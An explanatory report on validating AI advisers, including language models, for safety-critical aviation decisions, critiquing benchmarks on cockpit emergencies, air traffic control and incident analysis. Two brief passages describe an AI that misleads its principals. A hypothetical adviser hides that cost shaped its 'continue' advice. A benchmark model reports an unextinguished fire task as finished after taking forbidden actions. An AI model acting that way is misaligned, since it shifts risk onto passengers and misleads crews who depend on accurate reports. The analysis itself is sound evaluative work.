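# Statistical validation of AI systems for safety-critical decisions in aviation

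## What does an AI system do before a safety-critical decision, and what would validating it mean?

Statistical validation uses test results to estimate how often a system will fail in service, and how far off that estimate could be. Aviation now faces this problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because developers are proposing AI systems to help pilots, air traffic controllers and safety investigators make decisions where a wrong choice could kill people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists help for aircrew and controllers, flight operations support, drone operations, predictive maintenance and the analysis of safety data among the uses being explored. Some of these systems are small neural networks that perform one narrow calculation, while others are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it and can therefore answer questions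 in ordinary language.

### An engine warning in cruise

A twin-engine airliner is in cruise, two hours from its destination, when a warning reports low oil pressure in the left engine. The crew can continue and watch the engine, divert to a nearer airport, or shut the engine down, which on a twin also means landing soon. Any of these can be the wrong choice. If a sensor has failed and the engine is healthy, a shutdown gives up half the aircraft's thrust unnecessarily. If the engine is losing oil and the crew leave it running, it may seize. They have a written procedure and instruments that may or may not agree with the warning, and they must also consider fuel and weather. A language model in the cockpit reads the same data and advises them.

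AI could be used at several points in this example. Months before the warning, a system could search incident reports for similar warnings and their causes. When the warning sounds, it could find the right page of the manual. It could go further and recommend one of the options, or it could itself cut the fuel to the engine. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning borrows a similar division from research on automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing between alternatives, and carrying out the choice.

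### How an advisory tool assembles its advice

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an advisory tool built at Stanford University for the X-Plane flight simulator and tried on a simulated Airbus A320neo. The tool stays in the background until the aircraft raises a master warning or master caution, or the pilot asks for help. A plug-in then sends the flight parameters and every message from the aircraft's central monitoring system to a server, which looks up runways and weather at nearby airports and searches the manuals.

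That search uses retrieval-augmented generation. The team first cut the aircraft's documentation into short overlapping passages and used a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The server converts the query in the same way and picks the ten passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. These passages go into a single prompt with flight data, warnings and airport information, and a general-purpose language model (GPT-4o in the version they describe) uses it to write a short recommendation. The pilot can type further questions and makes the final decision.

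The system retrieves text because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements that a reader cannot easily spot without a separate check. Giving the model the right text lowers that risk but does not remove it, and Schlichting and colleagues still list invented or misplaced suggestions as a hazard. Other faults come from other parts of the chain. In the oil-pressure case, the search might return a passage for a different engine variant, or the weather report might be an hour old. The pilots who tried LeRAAT wanted it to have more information from the official notices that announce, among other things, closed runways. Without those notices, such a tool could rank first an airport where no aircraft can land that day. Testing the language model alone would miss these faults, so validation has to cover the whole chain.

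The trial involved only three professional pilots and two scenarios. In one, a fuel imbalance developed between Miami and San Francisco, and the tool identified a possible leak and ranked the airports for a diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the tool advised landing, since more systems might fail the longer the flight went on. The pilots liked having their position, their options and the reasons in one place. Those who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, although Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. Bad advice can also lead to a fast resolution, and two scenarios are too few to estimate how often the advice would be bad. The team fairly describes the work as an initial proof of concept.

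### Who decides

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority passes from the human to the machine. Its roadmap has levels 0 to 3, and its concept paper splits each of levels 1, 2 and 3 in two.

| Level | Who decides and who acts | In the engine-warning case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting old engine reports into a database |
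| 1A | The human decides and acts; AI gathers or analyses information | Showing the crew similar past warnings |
| 1B | The human decides and acts; AI supports the choice between options | Advising the crew to divert |
| 2A | AI acts automatically; the human can check every decision and override every action | Configuring the aircraft for an approach after the crew choose to divert |
| 2B | The human and AI share decisions; the human can still intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot that handles the engine while the pilot flies |
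| 3A | AI decides and acts; the human can override when an alert calls for it | Shutdown and diversion under the eye of a remote operator |
| 3B | AI decides and acts with no human involved | The same, with no operator |

LeRAAT and the adviser in the running example both fit level 1B. A system's level is fixed and reflects the most it can do, so an adviser that could also fly the diversion would count as level 2 even if crews never let it do so. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The 2024 paper covers systems up to level 2, and EASA (2026) is a later draft that extends to level 3.

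These levels describe authority as the designer intends it. In practice, a captain who has two minutes to decide and only the system's summary of the options may have little real control over the decision. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### What validation covers

NASA distinguishes verification from validation. Verification proves that "the product was done right", meaning that it meets every "shall" in its written requirements. Validation proves that "the right product was done", meaning that it does what its users need in the environment where they will use it. Suppose a requirement states that the adviser shall list, within five seconds, every airport in range with a runway of at least 2,000 metres. Engineers can verify that with a stopwatch and a map. The adviser could meet the requirement and still fail validation, for instance if crews put off the oil-pressure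 checklist to study the list. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data set" for the data with which they tune a model during development, and EASA's glossary keeps that usage, but a good score on such data is not validation in NASA's sense.

A validation result applies only within an operating domain, which is the range of aircraft, flight phases, weather, airspace and tasks the developer states the system is intended for. For the adviser, this might be one aircraft type with one engine variant, in cruise, on routes that stay within an hour of an airport. An oil warning during take-off would then be outside the domain, and successful cruise tests would not be evidence of how the adviser handles it. EASA expects applicants to state ranges for the operating parameters and record where one range depends on another. It also wants the scenarios to include degraded modes, in which the AI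 system is not performing as it should.

Engineers use the term failure condition for the effect of a failure or error on the aircraft or its occupants, and grade it as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses these grades and tells applicants to account, where relevant, for effects on other people, such as ground crew. The same wrong advice can lead to failure conditions of different grades. If the adviser wrongly recommends shutting down the left engine and the crew reject the advice after checking the gauges, the effect is some extra workload. If they comply, they lose a healthy engine. If they comply while the right engine is failing, they may lose both. A safety argument needs failure rates because more severe effects must be rarer.

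### What ten clean results show

Suppose the adviser faces ten engine warnings and never gives unsafe advice. Its observed failure rate is zero, but an adviser that fails on 10% of warnings would still have a 35% chance of the same result, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. With a failure rate of 26% the chance drops to about 5%, and with a rate of 50% to about one in a thousand. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. Ten cases without a failure therefore rule out rates above about 26%, but not lower ones.

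The 26% figure is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the results. For *n* cases without a failure, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It is not an estimate of how often the adviser fails. The true rate could be 1% or lower, and ten cases are too few to distinguish a rate that low from one near 26%.

The calculation also assumes that the ten cases are independent. Ten questions about one oil-pressure incident are not, since a model that misreads the incident will probably get most of them wrong together. At the extreme, they count as a single case, and one success leaves failure rates up to 95% plausible. If both of LeRAAT's scenarios had counted as successes, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 78%, however many pilots flew them. Test cases must also be independent of the training data, which is hard to ensure for language models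 because they may well have been trained on published reports of well-known accidents.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Aviation normally approves software based on how rigorously it was developed, rather than by counting its failures. EASA explains that in a conventional safety assessment, only hardware fails at random, and the reliability of a piece of software is "not quantified per se". Engineers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, trace each line of code to a requirement, and test until every requirement has passed and the tests have exercised the code. If the oil-pressure logic contains an error, someone can find the line that causes it and the requirement it breaks.

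A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts to fit data, and no engineer can point to the weight that means "advise a shutdown when gauge and warning agree". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that structural coverage, the usual check on test thoroughness, also stops working. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. In hand-written software, a branch that handles low oil pressure doesn't run until a test lowers the pressure, so the coverage figure shows that the test is missing. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage and the figure no longer shows whether the testing was thorough.

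EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends the old discipline to the data and the training process and adds evidence that the model works on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA calls this ability generalisation, but defines it only for new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover a fault that appears for the first time on a new engine.

Language models are a further difficulty because they can give different advice for the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that learned models produce consistent outputs for similar inputs. This is reasonable for the systems they have in mind, such as a compact network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, a function the company chose for its low risk. But a language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so identical cockpit data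 can yield "divert" on one run and "continue" on the next. Developers can switch off the random draw, but a small change in the wording of the prompt may still change the advice. If a model gives the wrong advice on one run in five for a particular warning, a tester who tries that warning once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Repeated runs expose the problem, but they do not add independent test cases.

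### What a single accuracy score hides

If counting failures must partly replace tracing, someone must define a failure. The obvious measure, the percentage of the adviser's choices that match an answer key, mixes together whether the advice is correct, whether a qualified crew would accept it, and whether it respects the duties owed to the people on board.

Correctness depends on facts, such as whether the engine was losing oil or whether the recommended airport was open and within range. Often nobody knows the engine's condition until mechanics have opened it. Acceptability depends on what the crew could know at the time. Suppose the gauge and warning agree, the procedure calls for a shutdown, the adviser recommends continuing, and an inspection later finds that one faulty sensor fed both the gauge and the warning. The advice was correct, but the crew would still have been right to refuse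 it. Acceptable advice can also be scored as wrong, as when two airports would serve equally well but the answer key lists only one.

An adviser can fail in its duties even when its facts are right and its recommendation is reasonable. Suppose the warning is milder and the procedure leaves the choice to the captain. The adviser ranks "continue to base" first because a diversion is expensive, but doesn't disclose that cost affected the ranking. Its facts are right and many captains would have continued anyway, yet it has moved some risk onto passengers without telling the captain, who is responsible for them. EASA describes its ethics theme as covering fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence, which only partly addresses a case like this.

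Suppose two advisers each match the key on 90 warnings out of 100, so both score 90%. In all ten of its misses, the first adviser chose a sensible airport that the key did not name. The second adviser's misses include two where it chose to shut down a healthy engine.

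## What have language models done when tested on aviation incidents and emergencies?

Most published tests of language models in aviation report a single score of this kind, often based on far fewer cases than answers. Researchers at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in Brazil led two studies in 2025 that gave the same questions to a language model and to pilots. Most later tests of stronger models have not included pilots in this way.

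### One incident, 53 questions

Investigators use the Critical Decision Method to work out why a crew acted as it did. An interviewer takes the crew back through the event, asks what they noticed and what else they considered, and follows up on their answers. Analysts then sort the material by hand, which can take days. De Morais, Strohm and colleagues, in *Cognition and Computation in Decision-Making*, tried to use a language model for part of this work.

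They replaced the interview with a fixed questionnaire of 53 items about one anonymised incident, an engine anomaly. Some items were multiple-choice (in which phase of flight did the anomaly first occur?), some asked for a rating from 1 to 5 (how confident was the crew in the cockpit alerts?), and some asked for free text. The respondents were 36 pilots with more than 500 flight hours each and 36 engineering graduate students with no aviation training. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model with about three billion weights, answered the same items. A second model, Zephyr-7B, graded Phi-3-Mini's answers for confidence, completeness and grounding in the narrative. Researchers often use one language model to grade another because expert graders are slow and expensive.

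Phi-3 chose the majority human answer on 78% of the multiple-choice items, compared with 65 to 70% for the novices and generally more than 85% for the pilots. On the rating items, its ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 0.38 points. It finished in about a minute, while each human analyst needed at least an hour. Its free-text answers were worse. It mentioned systems the aircraft did not have, attributed the first officer's actions to the captain, and claimed the crew had completed all checklists when the narrative implied they had completed only some. In an investigation, confusing who did what could put the blame on the wrong person.

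The scores are weak evidence that the model ranks between novices and pilots. De Morais and colleagues do not state how many of the 53 items were multiple-choice. Even if all of them were, and each counted as an independent case, a score of 78% would have a 95% interval of about 65% to 87%, which stretches from the novices' score to the pilots'. The items are not independent, because they all concern one incident. The correct answer to each multiple-choice item was also defined as the most common answer among the 72 participants, so the pilots supplied half the votes that set the answer key. Elsewhere the study describes the pilots' 85% as agreement with a consensus of investigators, so it is unclear whether the team marked everyone against the same key.

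An average error of 0.38 can also include a serious error on a single item. If nine ratings are off by 0.2 points and the tenth by 2, the average is 0.38, and the tenth might be the rating of how dangerous the anomaly was.

The team checked the judge, Zephyr, by hand on 40 randomly chosen answers and agreed with its labels on 78% of them, or about 31. The 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 88%, so Zephyr's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 37%. A judge with an error rate in that range can't show that another model fails less than 1% of the time, because most of the failures it flagged could be its own mistakes. The team also points out that the two models may make the same mistakes, since both were trained on Wikipedia and technical aviation texts. Zephyr may therefore miss an invented aircraft system in the other model's answer.

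De Morais and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They present their significance tests as prototypes for a larger study and plan to repeat the work on 10 to 50 or more incidents.

### Six choices under risk

In the second study, *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues asked 36 pilots, 36 lay participants and the same two models to make decisions rather than analyse a past one. They gave them six hypothetical scenarios, each with a safe option and a risky one. Three of the scenarios were operational. In the rescue dilemma, the choice was to return with 20 people already on board or to try for 30 more with a 50% chance of losing everyone. The last two scenarios came from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. It predicts that they will gamble to avoid a loss but prefer a sure thing when they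 stand to gain.

| Scenario | Pilots choosing the risky option | Lay participants | AI (one answer each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | Risky |
| Q2: rescue dilemma | 0% | 18% | Risky |
| Q3: certain deaths or a gamble | 100% | 65% | Risky |
| Q4: proceed despite a risk of serious failure | 0% | 31% | Risky |
| Q5: hold course through a storm | 0% | 47% | Risky |
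| Q6: certain rescues or a gamble | 43% | 47% | Safe |

The study's table gives the AI's results as 100% and 0%, but each percentage describes one system. De Morais and colleagues conclude that the model copies human biases in abstract problems and becomes "risk-seeking" and "utilitarian" in operational ones. Six answers are weak evidence for that. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce the predicted pair on Q3 and Q6 one time in four, and the risky choice in all three operational scenarios one time in eight. In the rescue dilemma, the gamble saves 25 people on average, compared with 20 for the alternative, and one question can hardly show whether a model that prefers the gamble has ignored a duty or only compared the averages.

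According to the study's methods section, the AI is a single case to be described without significance tests, but in the results section pilots and the AI differ significantly on Q1, Q4 and Q5, with an adjusted *p* below 0.005 by Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how often chance alone would divide the answers between two groups at least as unevenly as observed. Of the 37 decision-makers, 36 pilots and one AI, only one made the risky choice. If the AI did not differ from the pilots, each of the 37 would be equally likely to have made that choice, so the probability that the AI made it would be 1/37, or about 0.027. No result could be more extreme, so this is the smallest *p* that the comparison can give.

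The adjustment makes the discrepancy larger. De Morais and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises *p* values when researchers run several tests, because each extra test adds another chance of a fluke. Across six scenarios, it would raise 0.027 to 6/37, or about 0.16, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The reported value therefore cannot come from comparing 36 pilots with one AI. Repeated runs of the model could produce a value like it. If someone ran the model twice and entered the runs as two participants, *p* would fall to 1/703, or 0.0014, though there would still be only one AI. De Morais and colleagues do not report doing this.

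The comparison between pilots and lay participants has a proper sample in each group, and its results mostly hold. On Q1, no pilot and about eight of the 36 lay participants chose to turn off the radar. Fisher's test gives a two-sided *p* of 0.0051, slightly above the reported limit of 0.005, and the correction raises it to about 0.015. Counting the AI among the non-pilots lowers the corrected value to about 0.007, which is still above the limit. Q4 and Q5 stay below 0.005 after correction. Pilots were therefore more cautious than lay participants in all three operational scenarios, though the evidence on Q1 is weaker than the study reports.

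Some percentages in the table are also hard to match to groups of 36. Six people out of 36 are 17% and seven are 19%, so no whole number of people gives the 18% on Q2. The 65% on Q3 and the pilots' 43% on Q6 have the same problem. Missing answers could explain all three, since 6 of 34 is 18%, 22 of 34 is 65% and 15 of 35 is 43%, but there is no mention of any in the study.

Phi-3-Mini and Zephyr-7B were small models when the team used them, and developers have long since superseded both, so their successes and failures are not evidence of what a current model would do. Still, one model chose to turn off the weather radar, and that is a reason to ask other models the same question.

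### Emergency procedures in an executable cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models carry out emergency procedures in a software cockpit. The tests covered two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The captain flies, and the model acts as the pilot monitoring, who reads the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems.

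The model can read some values, such as oil pressure and warnings, and set others, such as the fuel pump switch. A third group is hidden, including whether an engine is running and whether there is a fire. The software changes a hidden value only when the model's actions meet conditions that the team took from the aircraft's handbook. For example, an electrical fire on the Cessna goes out only after the model has switched off the standby battery, main power, avionics and other electrical loads, closed the vents, turned off the cabin heat and air, and used the extinguisher. The run ends when the model submits its work or has used 48 turns.

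Scoring uses two lists that the model never sees. The first contains goals for the aircraft's final state, some marked as critical. The second contains safety constraints on the model's actions throughout the run. Some constraints forbid an action in certain conditions, such as opening the cabin vents during a fire. Others forbid an action at any time, such as feathering the healthy engine's propeller (turning its blades edge-on to the air so that it gives no thrust). A third kind requires an early action, such as setting the best gliding speed soon after an engine failure. A breach counts even if the model later reverses it, and the software does not indicate that a breach has occurred. A run succeeds only if it meets every goal and breaches no constraint.

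Twelve models each attempted 73 tasks three times, for 2,628 runs. Success rates ranged from 12.3% for Qwen3.5-122B to 72.6% for GPT-5.6-sol. The 1,604 failed runs divide as follows.

| What happened in the failed run | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, with no safety breach | 1,308 | 82% |
| Incomplete, with a safety breach | 276 | 17% |
| Complete, but with a safety breach on the way | 20 | 1% |

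In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the critical outcomes, such as restarting the engine, but left some other required item undone. That is less alarming than a safety breach, especially if a pilot can finish the checklist. But "no safety breach" means only that the model broke none of the listed constraints. The first row would also include a run in which the model did nothing forbidden but did too little to put out a fire.

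The choice of measure affects which model looks best. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs and breached a constraint in six. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in only 130 but breached a constraint in one. A developer who wanted an adviser that seldom does harm might prefer Gemini, although the evidence is slight. If the two models were equally likely to breach a constraint, chance alone would split seven breaches at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

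In one failed run, DeepSeek-v4-pro left the standby battery on during an electrical fire, reasoning that it should probably stay armed as in normal operation, so the fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times. The fire warning was lit each time, but the model concluded that the light might stay on until someone reset it. It then opened the vents and restored electrical power, both of which the handbook forbids until the fire is out, and submitted the task as finished. Nine of the twelve models failed all 30 of their runs on electrical fires.

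Many of these errors followed reasoning that would make sense on some other aircraft. With an engine fire on the Piper, three of the four models whose reasoning the team examined closed the cowl flap, which controls cooling air around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen. The Piper's handbook requires the flap to be open. Yuan and colleagues found such shared misconceptions in four of their twelve procedures. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 40% of the 20 tasks from those four procedures, compared with 80% of 20 other tasks that were about as hard for the weaker models. Across all twelve models, a success rate 10 points higher overall went with one about 4 points higher on the tasks with misconceptions and about 14 points higher on the matched tasks. General progress in language models seems to help less where an aircraft's procedures differ from common practice.

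Other failures had no apparent cause. Even GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 39 of the 73 tasks. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the steps omitted in a failed run appeared in another run of the same task by the same model. In these cases the model could produce the step but did not do so reliably, a kind of lapse that checklists are meant to prevent in people.

The team told the models to recall the emergency procedures from memory and gave them neither the text nor a tool to look it up. An adviser that retrieves the manual, as LeRAAT does, might avoid many of these errors, or it might read the right page and still skip a line. The benchmark did not test this. The team also did not report how pilots perform on the same tasks, so the 72.6% score cannot be compared with that of a pilot working from memory or with the checklist open.

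The 73 tasks are also variations on 12 procedures. Two tasks may differ only in which engine has failed or how a switch was set at the start. If each procedure counts equally, instead of each task, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate drops from 72.6% to 65.6%.

### Knowing the rules and predicting the flight path

Multiple-choice tests are easier to build than cockpit tests, but a model's knowledge of aviation is a poor guide to whether it can carry out a procedure. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of their models 1,200 multiple-choice questions from manuals and regulations. Qwen3.5-397B scored about as well as DeepSeek-v4-pro on the questions but succeeded in only 19% of cockpit runs, compared with 46% for DeepSeek.

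*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) is the broadest test of this knowledge, with 300 multiple-choice questions and 44 models. Half the questions concern ground operations at airports, and most of the rest cover international and US regulations. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 82.7%, up from about 75% for the best models of early 2025. Each model answered each question once. If the questions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the top score is about 78% to 87%.

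The human score used for comparison is an "informal expert reference" of around 95%. It comes from a quiz at a trade exhibition, where a small group of aviation professionals volunteered and answered only some of the questions, in uncontrolled conditions. The 12-point gap may well be real, but 95% is not a measured human baseline like the scores of De Morais's 36 pilots, whatever the faults of that study's answer key.

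Pre-Flight's answer key had faults as well. All 31 models that Brooker and Hughes analysed in detail missed the same nine questions. When Brooker and Hughes checked these, they found that two of the official answers were wrong and that the models had agreed on better ones. They corrected the key and marked several other questions for expert review. Four more questions refer to figures that the text-only test does not include. On a test where the best model misses 52 questions, a few faulty ones can change the ranking. If a test of the engine adviser had similar faults, it could not establish a failure rate of 1%, because errors in the key would be as common as errors in the advice.

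At least one of the nine was a genuine failure, similar to the Piper cowl flap case. A ground operations manual requires a safety cone under the aircraft's tail on arrival. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice but not the placement the manual requires.

The benchmark deliberately excludes safety-critical functions, and its questions come from public documents that the models may have seen in training. A high score would show that a model knows many of the rules that ground staff work with, but it would be very little evidence that the model can judge whether to shut down an engine with low oil pressure.

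*PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict an aircraft's motion. The team recorded training flights in two types of light aircraft and cut them into 708 segments. A model receives the recent positions and flight data and predicts the aircraft's next position and attitude, meaning its pitch and bank angles. The team tested 41 language models and then compared two of them, under several kinds of prompt, with forecasting software.

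The best specialised forecaster had a mean error of 7.0 on the team's scale, while the language models' errors ranged from 11.3 to 13.6. The gap was widest in climb and approach, where height, speed and configuration change together. Unlike the forecasters, the language models could follow written instructions. Wu and colleagues suggest using a language model to interpret what the crew want and a forecaster to make the numerical predictions. That seems sensible, although the test involved no decisions and had no human comparison group.

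The benchmark's combined score warrants some caution because 40% of it is for what the team calls instruction adherence and safety compliance. Half the marks for that part are for filling in every field, and a fifth are for correct formatting. GLM-4-9B-Chat produced valid values in 0.7% of its fields and still scored 70 out of 100 on this part. The 708 segments also come from only 53 flights, made over ten days around one airfield.

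### Air traffic control

An air traffic controller must give the right instruction and phrase it correctly, and a test can measure these separately. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, transcribed the radio exchanges of one light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. They gave the pilot's transmissions one at a time to nine models, had each model reply as the controller, and used the real controller's replies as the reference.

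They varied the prompt, the examples and the conversation history, and ran every combination three times. This produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies, all about one flight with 36 exchanges. The repeats show that the models' scores were stable from run to run, but not how the models would perform at other airports, in busier traffic or in an emergency.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, graded a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns, the names that identify aircraft on the radio, but only about 2.1 for operational correctness. Their replies sounded like a controller's but often gave the wrong instruction. The sample favored the models because it contained the replies that most resembled the real controller's.

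The check on this judge was more demanding than the one on Zephyr because Ghazanfari and colleagues deliberately included many replies that the judge had rated as poor. An expert re-scored 180 replies and gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with the judge's 2.89. Both ranked correctness as the weakest quality, but a 0.9-point difference matters a great deal if a safety argument depends on how many replies are acceptable. The expert worked alone and could see the judge's scores, which probably increased their agreement.

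The conversation history caused a type of failure that tests with single questions cannot reveal. With the most detailed prompt, models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" in the history made another more likely, until a model missed a required handover to the next controller. The same model handled the handover correctly when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's. A mistaken remark early in a conversation could similarly distort all of the engine adviser's later advice.

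As in the cockpit test, the models lacked information that a professional would have, in this case a radar picture, traffic positions and live weather. Some of their wrong instructions were guesses about these missing facts. The low correctness scores therefore apply to language models working from radio text alone. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that such models should stay outside the control loop for now, though they could draft routine messages for a controller to check.

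Understanding an instruction is easier than issuing one, but it has also proved difficult for language models. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 models on 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify the type of action in each transmission and its important details, such as the callsign, the taxiway and where the aircraft must stop. Five licensed controllers in Beijing rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of detail. They rated callsigns and runways among the most serious to miss and greetings the least serious.

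Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it picked out details, but only 0.26 when a transmission counted only if the action and every critical detail were right. GPT-5.1 did best under that stricter rule, with 0.42. The rule may penalize a few harmless differences in wording, but the large drop is still a fair warning, because an aircraft that has the right callsign and the wrong stopping point can end up on an active runway. These scores came from clean written transcripts. When the team had GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, work from speech recognition output instead, its strict score fell from 0.16 to zero. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which also evaluates models on air traffic control language by the consequences of their errors, warns against deploying any of the models it covers without further validation.

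The most favourable results come from analysing situations after the flight. At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their own positions by radio, and conflicts are common. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to classify each situation as normal or dangerous using radio transcripts and weather reports. The best set-ups typically scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed dangers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

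The 94 test scenarios were synthetic and all set at one airport in California. The team built each one around a chosen hazard or no hazard, and pilots confirmed that the label was unambiguous. Real situations are often ambiguous, and most are safe, whereas about two-thirds of the test scenarios were dangerous. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of dangerous situations and 90% of normal ones. If two-thirds of situations are dangerous, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If one in a hundred is dangerous, only about 8% are correct. The team tried only one real recording, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a pilot who had failed to give way.

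### Cases, repeats and human references

For each test, the table gives the largest number of cases that could reasonably count as independent. That number is often much smaller than the number of scored answers.

| Test | Cases | Repeated runs | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morais and colleagues, questionnaire | 1 incident | None reported | 36 pilots, 36 novices, 5 investigators |
| De Morais and colleagues, risky choices | 6 scenarios | None reported | 36 pilots, 36 lay participants |
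| Yuan and colleagues | 12 procedures (73 tasks) | 3 per task | Aircraft handbooks; no pilot group reported |
| Brooker and Hughes | 300 questions | None | Informal quiz of professionals |
| Wu and colleagues | 53 flights (708 segments) | None reported; random draw switched off | Recorded flight data only |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | 1 flight (36 exchanges) | 3 per combination | The real controller's replies; 1 expert grader |
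| Chang and colleagues | About 1.2 hours of traffic at one airport (1,000 transmissions) | None described | Labels reviewed with a controller and a pilot |
| Darrell and colleagues | 94 written scenarios at one airport | 6 prompt set-ups per model | Labels reviewed by pilots |

Even these counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, since the 53 flights share an airfield and many of the 300 questions share a manual. The executable cockpit is the test closest to the engine adviser's work, but it has only 12 procedures. A model that handled all 12 correctly would still have a 95% upper confidence bound of about 22% on its failure rate, even if the procedures were a random sample of the emergencies it would meet in service.

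## How reliable must the system be, and how much testing would show it?

Twelve procedures without a failure would still leave an upper bound of about 22% on a model's failure rate, which is too high for a system that advises on engine failures. A bound of 1% might also be too high, or it might be stricter than necessary, depending on what a wrong answer can lead to and how often the system could give one. Aviation authorities already set limits of this kind for aircraft systems and express them per flight hour.

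### Targets per flight hour

For large aeroplanes, the FAA accepts a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. EASA's counterpart guidance, AMC 25.1309, uses the same categories and probabilities. Each limit applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all engine thrust, not to all the aircraft's failures combined. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a major failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about 600 times, and a hazardous one about six times. A catastrophic one would have about a 6% chance of occurring at all.

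The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore limited all system failures together to one severe accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the resulting values because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying qualitative rules have been acceptably safe in service.

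Those qualitative rules matter for an AI adviser. No single failure, however improbable, is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The targets for small aircraft are looser. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) divides them into four classes, with these limits per flight hour:

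| Class | Typical aircraft | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| II | Several piston engines or turbine power, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| IV | Commuter aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

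The FAA derived the Class I limit in the same way as the British regulators, but from a worse accident record. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Because these aircraft are simpler, the FAA assumed ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, which gave a limit of one in a million per hour for each. By weight and engines, the Cessna in Yuan and colleagues' cockpit test belongs in Class I and the Piper in Class II. An adviser that caused a catastrophic failure condition once in 2 million hours would meet the Cessna's limit, but its failure rate would be five times the Piper's limit.

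### Why software gets a level and not a probability

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails because pumps wear out and no two are quite alike. Software does not wear out. If a program gives the wrong output in some situation, every copy in the fleet will do so whenever exactly that situation recurs. Adding a second identical computer protects well against a broken circuit, but the second computer runs the same program and so makes the same errors.

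Regulators assign software an assurance level, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition to D for software that could contribute only to a minor one. Higher levels require more rigorous development and checking. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the warning in DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Teams develop Level A software with the greatest care, but nobody claims to have measured that it fails only once in a billion hours.

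The relationship between the level and the target is still disputed. EASA explained in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) that for development errors it translates a target such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. It had proposed to write this into its guidance as a safety objective. Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective, others also found the idea controversial, and EASA withdrew the text.

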